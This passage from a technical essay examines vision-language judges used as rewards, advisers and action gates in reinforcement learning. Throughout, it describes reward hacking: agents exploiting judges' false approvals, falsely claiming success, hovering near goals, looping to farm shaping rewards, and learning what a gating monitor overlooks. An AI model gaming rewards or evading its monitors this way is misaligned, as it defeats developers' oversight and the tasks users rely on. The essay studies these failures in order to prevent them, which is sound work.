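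The ablations removed one part at a time. Without the VLM's verdict, agents could earn a high reward by imitating the expert's arm movements without moving the object. Without frame selection, the VLM judged the last frame of each episode, where the arm sometimes hid the object, and agents learned less. Without the exploration reward, the verdicts were more reliable than those based on last frames, but successes were too rare for the agent to learn efficiently. Liu and colleagues gave the verdict a weight of 10. At a weight of 1, the exploration reward dominated and the agent learned poorly on one of two tasks, while at 50 training became unstable on the other.

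They also measured the VLM's accuracy on the runs the agent produced during training, which are more informative than a fixed test set. Frame selection raised accuracy on all three tasks they examined, with fewer VLM calls.

VLMeg did better than five trained judges on all 12 simulated tasks, and better than RoboReward on three tasks with a real arm, where a person could step in during training. I'm not convinced this settles whether verdicts are better than progress scores. VLMeg also used a generated video, an exploration reward and a much stronger VLM, and agents did far worse when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-5.5. No ablation tested progress scores from GPT-5.5 in the same setup.

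Frame selection may also allow reward hacking. Because the program picks the most promising frame from the whole episode, an agent that closes a drawer and then reopens it could still get full reward.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding delay

A judge that scores every step can cause reward hacking even when its scores are accurate. Suppose an agent earns the judge's progress score at each step, and finishing pays 1 and ends the run. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before. An agent that hovers just short of the goal, at a score of 0.9, earns

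$$0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.99^2 \times 0.9 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.99} = 90$$

while finishing at once earns 1. The best policy is never to finish.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Let $\Phi(s)$ be the score, or potential, of state $s$. Instead of the score itself, the agent receives the discounted change in it, added to the task's own reward $R$:

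$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. An agent that moves from a potential of 0 to 0.9 receives $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$. Each further step at 0.9 then costs it $0.9 - 0.891 = 0.009$, and if it hovers forever, those costs add up to exactly what it gained. Over a run of $T$ steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

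The theorem says that a policy is optimal with the reward $R + F$ exactly when it is optimal with $R$ alone. It has several conditions:

- The potential has to be a fixed function of the state, and the shaping term has to use the same $\gamma$ as the agent.
- If runs end, the final state has to have a potential of 0, whether the agent has succeeded or failed.
- The shaping term may change the reward but not how the environment responds to actions.

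Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an added reward without this form changes the best policy for some combination of environment and task reward.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook, but without it an agent can earn more by stopping early than by finishing the task. Suppose a computer-use agent can end a run at any time, and the program keeps the potential of the last screen. If the agent stops after 10 steps on a screen with potential 0.9, it earns $0.99^{10} \times 0.9 \approx 0.81$. If it takes 100 steps to finish properly, it earns about 0.37 from the task reward and 0.37 from a final potential of 1, or 0.74 in total. With final potentials set to 0, it earns nothing for stopping early and 0.37 for finishing.

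A developer can compute the plain change in progress from GVL's estimates, but these changes cancel exactly only if the discount $\gamma$ is 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that keeps moving between 0 and 0.9 gains about 0.45 in total, which is much less than 90 but still rewards it for doing nothing useful.

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a misleading potential can still waste a lot of training by slowing the agent's search for that policy. The policy is also best only as measured by the task reward. In Assemble-Nut, the VLM's false verdicts were the task reward, so shaping would have preserved the policy that exploited them.

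### Asking the judge four times

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) try to make the verdict itself more reliable. They train computer-use agents on tasks that one VLM writes, with rewards from another. The judge evaluates each run four times, with some randomness in its answers, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if all four verdicts are "success". The judge sees every screenshot but not the agent's written responses, because an agent may claim success when it has failed.

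To test these choices, Yang and colleagues labelled some recorded runs by hand and measured each version of the judge on them. They also trained an agent with each version. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge approves, and all figures are percentages:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate of the trained agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All screenshots | 53.7 | 61.7 | 25.6 |
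| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3 | 74.5 | 24.0 |
| All screenshots, four unanimous verdicts | 61.5 | 51.1 | 27.2 |

The more precise the judge, the better the agent trained with it performed, even though the more precise judges had lower recall. This supports the view that false approvals do more harm than false rejections, but the differences are small and the test tasks come from only three programs.

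Including the agent's responses increased false approvals by about 76% and correct approvals by only 21%. A judge can be more accurate overall and still be a worse source of reward, so this result is compatible with *OSReward*, where judges became less accurate without the agent's thoughts and actions. The agent also controls what it writes, so training can easily turn occasional false claims of success into regular ones.

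Voting removed about 40% of the false approvals and 17% of the correct ones. If the four verdicts had been independent, it would have removed far more of both. A judge that approves 10% of failures would approve the same failure four times in only 1 case in 10,000, and recall would have fallen to about 14% instead of 51.1%. The judge evidently tends to repeat its verdict, right or wrong, so voting mostly removes chance errors. An agent can't learn to exploit chance errors anyway, and a trick that works every time would still pass all four votes.

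The gains on the full benchmark, OSWorld, were modest. The stronger of the two agents rose from 17.7% to 18.2% after training on the generated tasks, and to 20.2% after more training on the test tasks, where the judge again provided the reward. The gain was larger on tasks that were possible, from 11.3% to 15.8%. The agent had become worse at recognising impossible tasks, and Yang and colleagues suspect that false approvals made it overconfident. Adding impossible tasks to the training set reduced the problem.

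### Tracking objects over time

A judge can also use the fact that objects don't jump around. *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called T²-VLM. At the start of an episode, a VLM divides the task into subgoals, such as "the red cube is in the red bowl", and identifies which ones already hold. It also writes code that lists where an object could be if a subgoal were fulfilled and where it could be if not. After that, the VLM is no longer needed. A vision model tracks the objects from frame to frame, and a particle filter updates the estimate of which subgoals hold by keeping 100 guesses and favouring those that fit the objects' positions.

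On recorded runs of sorting cubes into bowls, a VLM that judged every step got 68.8% of the subgoals right, compared with 94.6% for T²-VLM using the same VLM. When T²-VLM's filter started from random guesses instead of the VLM's answers, it got 81.7% right. About half of the improvement seems to come from position tracking and the code, which together are close to a fixed check based on camera measurements. The other half depends on the VLM's initial answers.

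These accuracy figures come from a mixture of expert and random runs, so they don't show how accurate T²-VLM is when it judges an agent trained on its rewards. The training results, from four simulated tasks with three training runs each, are more relevant. Agents trained with T²-VLM completed about as many subgoals as agents trained on the simulator's own reward, and more than agents trained with *RL-VLM-F*.

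Tracking helps when the arm briefly hides an object or the VLM misreads a single image. It may not help when the view stays misleading from one image to the next. The filter uses positions in the image, so if the camera is directly overhead, a cube that the robot holds above a bowl could look the same as one inside it.

Agents may also be able to exploit the reward formula. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as a weighted sum of the *absolute* changes in the subgoals. Taken literally, this rewards the agent for removing a cube from the bowl and again for putting it back. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 per change, repeating this forever would give a discounted return of 100. Their agents don't seem to have learned this loop, and the program may handle lost progress differently. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive.

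### Retraining the judge on the agent's own runs

Voting and tracking don't correct the judge's lasting errors. A developer can correct them by labeling some of the agent's recent runs and retraining the judge on those labels, much as Christiano and colleagues did with human comparisons.

The most useful runs to label are those the judge has approved. In the example with 5% true success, 100 approved runs would contain about 68 failures the judge had missed, while 100 runs picked at random would contain only 9 or 10. The developer would have to repeat the labeling as training goes on, because the agent may find new errors in the retrained judge.

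The labels have to come from somewhere other than the judge. In *RL-VLM-F*, one VLM provides all the labels, so retraining never corrects that VLM's consistent mistakes. People, a separate judge or a fixed check could provide better labels, though Hu and colleagues caution that agents may be able to game even fixed checks of evidence such as a web address or the state of a form.

Retraining a large VLM judge also takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues considered fine-tuning theirs during reinforcement learning but decided that this might be too computationally demanding to be practical. A smaller judge trained for the task would take less compute to update.

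Another option is to change the tasks instead of the judge. *WEBSERV* (2025) describes WebRL, an earlier system for web agents, as a curriculum in which agents generate new tasks from their previous runs. New tasks can make the judge's errors less harmful if the agent can complete the tasks fairly often, but they don't correct those errors. At a 50% success rate, the judge from the first example would have a precision of 90% instead of 32%, at least until the agent learned which failures the judge approves.

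## Whether agents learn from recommendations or come to depend on them

An agent that trains with a judge's advice in its input may learn the task or only learn to follow advice. In the alarm example, the agent follows the advice to set the minutes to 00 and earns a reward. It may have learned to compare the time on the screen with the time the user asked for, or it may have learned only to follow the advice, which earns the same reward as long as the advice is present and correct.

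An agent trained with recommendations can learn from them or come to depend on them. When an advised step goes well, a policy gradient update raises $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)$, the probability of the action with the advice present. The probability without the advice, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, changes only because the same weights produce both probabilities, and it is not guaranteed to rise.

### Testing with the advice removed, and with wrong advice

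A developer can test whether an agent has learned from advice or come to depend on it by removing the advice and comparing the agent with one that never had any. Suppose an agent sets 90% of alarms correctly with advice and 50% without it. If a second agent, given the same training but no advice, sets 40% correctly, the first agent learned something from the advice, even though it still does much better with help. If the second agent sets 60% correctly, training with advice made the first agent worse at working alone.

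A developer can also test the agent with wrong advice, such as "Set the minutes to 15." An agent that understands the task should ignore this and do about as well as the agent that never received advice. If it does much worse, it is following advice without checking it against the screen.

Only the wrong-advice test is informative for an agent whose weights stay fixed, like those HiViG's critic advised. Such an agent can't learn from advice, so removing the advice returns it to its earlier performance.

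### Hints for groups in which every attempt fails

The clearest tests with advice removed come from language models that solve mathematics problems. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, or succeeds at all eight, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0.

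If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$s(p; G) = 1 - p^G - (1 - p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.01$ and makes $G = 8$ attempts, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is about 8%, so the model usually learns nothing from the problem. A hint that raises $p$ to 0.25 raises this chance to 90%. A typical group then has two successes with advantages of about +1.73 and six failures with about −0.58. A hint that gives the whole solution would raise $p$ to 1, and the model would again have no signal because every attempt would succeed.

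The general rule in Self-Hinting is therefore to add a hint only when all the attempts earn the same reward. The algorithm that Liao and colleagues ran is narrower and adds one only when all of them fail, since a problem the model always solves needs no hint. The model writes the hint itself from a reference solution, as a plan without the calculations. If all eight attempts still fail, it tries a more detailed hint, up to a third level. (Liao and colleagues call their method SAGE, but it is a different method from the SAGE that plays CardMaze.)

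This rule also reduces the hints without a schedule. As the model improved during training, fewer groups failed completely, so fewer problems needed a hint.

Liao and colleagues tried sampling attempts with the hint and then training the model as if the hint had been absent, which matches how the model is ultimately used. Average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. The attempts came from the hinted policy, so they were a poor match for the unhinted policy that the update was changing.

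### Hint reliance

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model to write the hints, and measure how much a successful attempt owes to its hint. For a question $q$, a hint $h$ and an attempt $\tau$, hint reliance is

$$\rho(\tau; q, h) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q + h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

If the attempt is equally likely with and without the hint, $\rho$ is 0. If the hint makes it 100 times more likely, $\rho$ is about 4.6.

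Their example is an equation containing $x^2 - 5x + 6$. The hint "try factoring the left-hand side" names a strategy the model might have tried anyway, so a solution that follows the hint is still fairly likely without it. The hint "note that $x^2 - 5x + 6 = (x-2)(x-3)$" gives the decisive step. A solution that starts from these factors is much less likely without the hint. It may also leave out the factoring itself, in which case training never reinforces the step the model was missing. For the phone agent, "check every part of the time before saving" would be the strategy, and "set the minutes to 00" would be the decisive step.

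Xia and colleagues connect reliance to success without the hint. Let $\rho_c$ be the average reliance of the correct attempts, $p_h$ the success rate with the hint and $p$ the rate without it. Then

$$p \ge p_h \, e^{-\rho_c}$$

If hinted attempts succeed half the time and $\rho_c$ is 0.7, the model must succeed at least 25% of the time without hints. If $\rho_c$ is 4.6, this minimum drops to 0.5%.

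This bound describes the model before the update, so it doesn't prove that training on hinted attempts will help. It also means that a hint can't make the model succeed often on the hardest questions without high reliance. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts without a hint and half the time with one, $\rho_c$ has to be at least $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$.

The reward for the hint writer reflects this tradeoff:

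$$R(q, h) = s(p_h; G) \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\max(\hat{\rho}_c, 0)}{0.3}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\rho}_c$ is the reliance divided by the length of each attempt. Suppose one hint leads to one success in eight attempts with $\hat{\rho}_c = 0.05$, and another leads to four in eight with $\hat{\rho}_c = 0.3$. Their rewards are about 0.56 and 0.37, so training pushes the writer toward the first hint, even though it leads to fewer successes.

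With this reward, the hints became shorter and contained less algebra. For one geometry problem, the writer produced an 18-word hint about introducing a parameter and eliminating it, while a writer trained without the reliance term produced 108 words that set up the equations. The other published example is less convincing because the supposedly conceptual hint nearly gives away the answer. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and the hint mentions a result "just above 25".

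### Results without hints

Both studies tested the trained models without hints. The figures are average accuracy in percent on six sets of mathematics problems. The row for GPT-5.2 is an earlier method, Scaf-GRPO, which Liao and colleagues reran on the same problems:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 | 65.8 |
| GRPO, never hinted | 21.9 | 41.1 | 68.7 |
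| Hints from GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 |
| Self-Hinting | 23.9 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Learning to Hint, no reliance term | 23.7 | 42.7 | – |
| Learning to Hint | 24.6 | 44.2 | – |

The models trained with Self-Hinting and Learning to Hint did better than models that were never given hints, contrary to the sceptics' prediction. Without the reliance term, scores fell by 0.9 and 1.5 points and reliance on hints rose steadily during training, but the models still beat GRPO. So some reliance on hints during training doesn't prevent learning.

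Hints from GPT-5.2, a stronger model, gave slightly worse results than no hints, while hints that the small models wrote for themselves improved all three. The largest available VLM may therefore not be the best adviser. Liao and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2's hints revealed too much.

The gains are only a few points, and training with hints took longer. Self-Hinting took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and Learning to Hint took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per step. Every method trained for the same number of steps, so GRPO without hints might close part of the gap with equal computing time.

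These results are about written reasoning, so applying them to visual agents is an inference. The hint writers could also see a correct solution, while a VLM looking at a phone screen usually has to work out the right action itself. The studies therefore show that a model can learn from mostly sound hints, but not what it learns from an adviser that is often wrong.

### When hinted attempts dominate training

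Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ADHint*, found clear signs of dependence in VLMs that answer questions about images, such as geometry diagrams. These models are closer to visual agents, although they don't act in an environment. For every question, the model makes some attempts with a hint and some without. The hint is the opening part of a stronger model's solution.

Many earlier methods put hinted and unhinted attempts into one GRPO group. Suppose three of four hinted attempts succeed and one of four unhinted attempts does. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. Most of the positive advantages go to hinted attempts, and most of the negative ones go to unhinted attempts. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model this way, its reward on hinted attempts kept rising while its reward on unhinted attempts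 collapsed.

ADHint adjusts the advantages for how hard each kind of attempt is, hinted or unhinted. For each kind, it divides the whole group's average reward by that kind's average reward. It then multiplies the advantages of successes by this ratio and divides the advantages of failures by it. In the example, the unhinted success now gets +2 and each hinted success gets +0.67. The hinted failure gets −1.5 and each unhinted failure gets −0.5.

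On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ADHint averaged 58.6% over six benchmarks when tested without hints, compared with 56.5% for GRPO trained without hints. Pooling the attempts again reduced ADHint's average to 57.7%, a much smaller drop than the collapse during training would suggest.

Three earlier hint methods scored 51.8%, 43.7% and 25.6%, all worse than GRPO trained without hints. Two of them gave so much help that rewards during training exceeded 0.9. High scores with hints and poor scores without them would be expected from agents that depend on hints. Zhang and colleagues ran these methods on harder problems than the methods' developers had used, and some runs crashed, so the figures may understate what the methods can do.

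### What wrong advice does

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, measured how household agents respond to warnings that are partly wrong. EMBGuard is a VLM that receives an image of the scene and a proposed action. It names the type of risk and describes the hazard, for example an electrical risk from watering a plant above a power strip. In a simulated house, three agents received warnings from several such guards just before a risky step. The researchers then checked whether each agent chose the precaution that people had marked as correct:

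| Warning | Correct precaution chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Risk type and hazard both right | 90.4% |
| Risk type wrong, hazard right | 78.5% |
| Hazard wrong, risk type right | 58.6% |
| Both wrong | 28.4% |

Naming the wrong hazard did more harm than naming the wrong risk type, probably because the agent uses the hazard to identify which object to deal with. An agent warned about the power strip can move it, even if the warning wrongly calls the danger a fire risk.

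The agents evidently don't just ignore bad warnings, but we can't tell from the breakdown how much harm those warnings cause, because it has no unwarned agent for comparison. The bad warnings were also the guards' own mistakes rather than randomly assigned, so a scene that confused a guard may have confused the agent too. A proper test would give the same agent a correct warning, a wrong warning and no warning in the same scene.

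Fully correct warnings may be rare in practice. On 329 real photographs, the best model named the right hazard in only about a third of the risky scenes it flagged.

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, do include the comparison with no advice. They trained a small VLM to write a hint for a larger one, which then answers a multiple-choice question about a photograph. The hint writer doesn't see the correct answer. A repair is a wrong answer that becomes right with the hint, and a harm is a right answer that becomes wrong. The counts below follow from the published rates on 1,145 questions:

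| Model receiving the hint | Wrong without hint | Repaired | Right without hint | Harmed | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 249 | 123 | 896 | 54 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 196 | 121 | 949 | 33 | 88 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 179 | 82 | 966 | 39 | 43 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 103 | 39 | 1,042 | 32 | 7 |

Hints helped all four models, but for Claude 4.5 Opus the harms nearly cancelled the repairs. Its hints were ones written for Haiku, which may explain part of this. The rest is arithmetic. With accuracy $B$ before the hint, repair rate $R$ and harm rate $H$, accuracy changes by

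$$\Delta = (1 - B)R - BH$$

For hints to help, the harm rate has to stay below about a tenth of the repair rate at $B = 0.91$, and below about a fiftieth at $B = 0.98$. An adviser that helps an agent early in training can therefore hurt it later, even if the quality of the advice never changes.

These harms come from hints that were meant to help, so they don't show what a deliberately wrong hint would do. The models also answer single questions, while an agent acts over many steps. An agent that takes a wrong turn after bad advice may recover a few steps later, or may already have done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

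### Stronger guidance helps only when it fits the evidence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, give a formula for when guidance helps. A harness is the set of subgoals and instructions that a developer puts around an agent. At a given stage, some courses of action still allow the agent to complete the task and others don't. Guidance multiplies the probability of each course by a weight and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Let $\Gamma$ be the log of the average weight on the recoverable courses minus the log of the average weight on the others. Then

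$$P(\text{recoverable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\omega + \Gamma)}}$$

where $\omega$ is the log-odds without guidance. The guidance helps if $\Gamma$ is positive and hurts if it is negative.

Suppose the agent stays on a recoverable course 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5. Guidance that doubles the weight on recoverable courses raises the odds to 3, or 75%, while guidance that doubles the weight on unrecoverable courses lowers them to 0.75, or 43%. Quadrupling the weight instead gives 86% and 27%.

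According to Wang and colleagues, strengthening guidance increases its effect but never reverses it. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose guidance doubles the weight on every recoverable course of action. Of ten equally likely bad courses, it leaves the weight on nine unchanged and multiplies the weight on the tenth by 8. The weight on bad courses is then multiplied by 1.7 on average, which is less than 2, so the guidance helps. If stronger guidance squares these factors, the averages become 4 for recoverable courses and 7.3 for bad ones, so the guidance hurts. Advice that is mostly sound but puts a large weight on one bad action can do more damage when the agent follows it more closely.

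Their experiment on reading charts gave agents increasing amounts of guidance. The rate of made-up answers rose from 0.20 to nearly 0.90 when the guidance contradicted the chart, but stayed near 0.35 when the guidance matched it. This supports the claim that more bad guidance does more harm, but it doesn't show that more good guidance helps, since the rate didn't fall when agents got more of it.

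In practice, advice to a visual agent needs to fit what is on the screen. "Set the minutes to 00" is good advice while the time picker shows 7:30, but not if the app has already moved on and the judge is using an old screenshot.

### Fading, asking when unsure, and withholding at random

One remedy for dependence is to fade the advice out during training. Researchers have tested this on visual agents, although the advice was not in the agent's input. Found-RL reduces the weight of driving suggestions over time. In *GTR*, fading out the corrections made the agent's thoughts collapse again. A fixed schedule removes help whether or not the agent has learned to do without it. ADHint instead sets the length of its hints by how often the model fails a question. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this with a schedule that shortened all hints over time, the change made training unstable near the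 end and lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 57.6%.

Advice can also stop partway through a single run. On one programming task, an agent with instructions for all ten steps got stuck revising its intermediate decisions, while an agent with instructions for only the first three finished the task. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where stronger agents did best with fewer guided steps. Neither the programming task nor the simulations used a visual agent.

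Another remedy is to ask for advice only when the agent is unsure. Bonetta and colleagues' SAGE does this with visual agents in simple games. Tested without the adviser, the trained agents' results ranged from a perfect score on CardMaze to a clearly worse score on LavaGap than that of agents that never had advice. Queries become rarer as the agent grows more confident, so no schedule is needed to phase them out. The weakness is that a confident agent won't ask for advice even when it is wrong, for example if it gives "OK" a probability of 95% while the screen reads 7:30.

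A separate model could predict failures in place of the agent's own confidence. Hou and colleagues trained one that rated a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success about 80% of the time. But only 25% to 43% of the questions it flagged led to failures, so many hints would still go to models that were about to answer correctly. The researchers leave hinting based on these predictions to future work.

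The remaining remedy is to withhold advice at random, for example in half of the training runs. The agent then has to earn some of its reward alone, and the developer can see throughout training how well it does without help. On hard tasks, however, most of the unadvised runs will fail, and the agent will learn little from them. With GRPO, the developer would also have to keep advised and unadvised runs in separate groups or apply a correction like ADHint's.

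SAGE, Found-RL and GTR don't test withholding advice at random. ADHint comes closest, because its models attempt every question both with and without a hint, but the split between the two is fixed and the models only answer questions. A developer who tries random withholding on a phone agent could also make the advice deliberately wrong in some of the advised runs. The agent would then get more reward by checking the advice against the screen than by copying it.

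## Whether one judge should hold all three roles

A judge that can advise an agent can also score its runs and check its actions. Using one judge for all three roles saves on training labels, which are expensive. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, had people label 52,000 steps by phone agents as right or wrong. They used the resulting judge both to reward an agent and to re-rank its actions, with no new labels for the second use. But a mistake by the judge can then affect the agent through more than one role.

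### One judge for reward and re-ranking

Half of the 52,000 steps came from agents attempting whole tasks on emulated phones, and half from AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone use. People supplied the verdicts, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons. The judge is a fine-tuned copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same VLM that acts as the agent.

During training, each step earns

$$r_t = w_p \, J(g, o_t, a_t) + w_f \, F(a_t)$$

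where $F$ is a reward for correctly formatted actions and $w_p$ and $w_f$ are weights. PPO then updates the policy. The formula has no term for completing the task, so the agent learns about success only through the judge. The network that estimates the usual result also starts from the judge's weights, so the judge's errors can affect both parts of the advantage.

For re-ranking, the judge chooses among three proposed actions at each step. The main test was AndroidWorld, with 116 tasks:

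| Agent | Success rate | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training, no judge | 32.8% | 38 |
| No further training, judge re-ranks actions | 37.9% | 44 |
| Trained on outcome reward from a fixed check | 37.0% | 43 |
| Trained on process reward from the judge | 40.5% | 47 |

Chen and colleagues did not test the judge in both roles at once anywhere in the paper. Adding the two gains would give 45.6%, but the real figure would probably be lower, because an agent trained on the judge's scores already favours actions the judge scores highly, which leaves less for re-ranking to improve.

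Much of the 7.7-point gain from process reward may also come from training of any kind, since training with outcome reward gave a 4.2-point gain. The 3.5-point difference between the two gains amounts to four tasks.

Re-ranking did better than reward on AndroidControl, where the agent predicts single steps from recorded screens. The agent chose the right type of action 77.4% of the time without help, 79.6% after training on the judge's reward, and 81.7% when the judge ranked five candidates. But the agent could get most of this gain without the judge. With three candidates, ranking them by the agent's own probabilities gave 80.8%, and using the judge gave 81.1%. The paper calls the judge's advantage substantial, but the difference here is only 0.3 points. The agent and judge started from the same model, so they may prefer the same actions.

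### One score as a filter and as a reward

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, compared a filter with a reward directly, although their signal comes from the agent itself and not from an outside judge. After each move, the agent's own VLM considers the state before and the state after. It scores every possible action from −5 to 5 for how likely that action is to have caused the change. The consistency score compares the action actually taken with the best alternative:

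$$c_t = \frac{v(a_t) - \max_{a \neq a_t} v(a)}{10}$$

Suppose the agent moves right in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. If "right" gets a 5 and the next best action gets a 0, the consistency score is 0.5. If a wall blocks the move, nothing changes, and "right" explains the result no better than any other blocked move. The score is then about 0 or lower, so the agent gains little from pushing against walls.

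As a filter, the program rejected actions with a consistency score below 0.1 or 0.2. This raised success by about 5% over VAGEN, an earlier method that trains agents to predict the next state. Using the same score as a training reward raised success to more than 40% above the filter's level. This must be a relative gain, because the reward-trained agent leads VAGEN by less than 40 points on every benchmark. Liu and colleagues didn't add the filter to the reward-trained agent.

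The score also works a little like a recommendation, because the agent explains its last move in writing before it chooses the next one. A version of the method that the paper lists as having no consistency reward averaged 76% success, compared with 56% for VAGEN. The full version added the reward, an outside judge and finer credit assignment, and reached 81%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the written explanation.

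Setting the reward's weight too high, at 0.5, cut success in Sokoban from 58% to 29%, because the agent favoured moves that were easy to explain over moves that solved the puzzle. The score also became useless when the VLM could see the agent's earlier actions, because it could copy the answer from them. Success was then 39%, slightly below VAGEN's 41%. An outside judge that relies on the agent's own account of its actions could fail in much the same way.

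### Written feedback turned into a reward

Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, start with something that looks like a recommendation. After each attempt by a simulated robot arm, a small VLM receives some of the frames, the instruction, a list of error types and a short history of recent attempts. It writes a structured account of what went wrong and what to do next. The robot's policy never receives this text, however. The program turns it into a vector $z_f$, maps the camera images into the same space, and rewards the agent for moving closer to it:

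$$r_t^{\text{fb}} = w_t \tanh\left(\frac{\gamma \, \psi_{t+1} - \psi_t}{\tau}\right), \qquad \psi_t = z_t \cdot z_f$$

Here $z_t$ is the vector for the current image, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the reward levels off. The weight $w_t$ is higher near important moments, such as when the gripper suddenly gets closer to the goal. The difference inside the brackets has the form of potential-based shaping, but the tanh and the changing weight prevent the terms from cancelling, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply. The program combines this reward with one for progress towards the goal and reduces the weight of both as the agent improves.

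The best alternative, FuRL, also uses a VLM reward but no written feedback. Compared with FuRL, LAGEA raised average success from 64.6% to 70.4% on ten tasks with random goals, from 76% to 80% with fixed goals, and from 44.2% to 51.7% on four tasks in another simulator. The headline gains of 9%, 5.3% and 17% are relative increases, not percentage points. All of the gain on fixed goals comes from two of the ten tasks.

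Agents averaged 98.9% success over six tasks with structured feedback and 78.9% with free-form text. Nearly all of that difference came from pushing an object and pressing a button. Success at pressing the button was 93% with structured feedback and 10% with free-form text. An agent that could read the text might cope better with loose wording. LAGEA shows that advice can become a useful reward, but Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test an agent that could read it, so we don't know whether the same advice would help more as input to the agent.

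### Errors that the roles share

The best argument for combining the roles is that they act at different times. Reward makes the agent propose fewer bad actions, a recommendation can help with a step the agent hasn't learned yet, and an action check can catch some of the bad actions that remain. But the check adds most when it catches mistakes that the reward didn't already discourage.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad actions pass both. If one judge does both jobs and repeats its verdicts, up to 10% pass. In general, for miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation $\kappa$ between the errors,

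$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \kappa \sqrt{m_1 (1 - m_1)\, m_2 (1 - m_2)}$$

With both rates at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

Training an agent on a judge's reward can raise the share of the agent's bad actions that the judge misses. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 bad actions a month and the judge recognises 900 of them. Training cuts those 900 to 100 but leaves the 100 that the judge misses, so the judge now misses half of the remaining 200. If the same judge is also the gate, 100 bad actions get through each month, as many as before training. A separate gate that still misses 10% would let through 20. If training also reinforces the actions that the judge wrongly approves, the shared judge lets through more than 100.

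However, using a second model doesn't make the errors independent. In *OSReward*, strong judges from different companies tended to be wrong about the same runs. A gate that uses different evidence may help more than one that uses a different model. For example, the gate could be a program that reads the time from the phone's list of screen elements while the reward judge looks at screenshots.

Training on a monitor's verdicts can also make it less effective as a monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found this with a language model in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their experiments, simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The pattern of a judge's errors may therefore matter more than its benchmark score when a developer chooses one for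 training.

As of September 2026, OpenAI says its practice is to hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, from the graders that help set the model's reward. This leaves the reasoning available for monitoring. But according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders had access to the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

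Combining recommendation with reward can remove another safeguard, because an agent that learns only from the judge's reward has no independent signal that the judge's advice was bad. For example, a judge that misreads 7:30 as 7:00 could recommend tapping "OK", approve the tap, and then reward the run, all because of the same misreading.

The developer may not notice either. If the gate blocks fewer actions as training goes on, the judge's own statistics can't show whether the agent is improving or learning what the judge overlooks.

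### What a gate does during training

A gate that operates during training also changes what the agent learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe this with a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one function to the usual description of an environment:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. Without a gate, it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$.

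Whether the agent learns to take the gate into account depends on the algorithm. Three of the algorithms they studied estimate the value of the action that took effect, using the update target

$$R + \gamma \, Q(s', a')$$

They differ in which next action $a'$ they use. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. Virtual Sarsa uses one drawn from the agent's policy, whether or not the gate would allow it. Empirical Sarsa uses the one that takes effect. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep changes that increase the total reward, instead of estimating values in this way.

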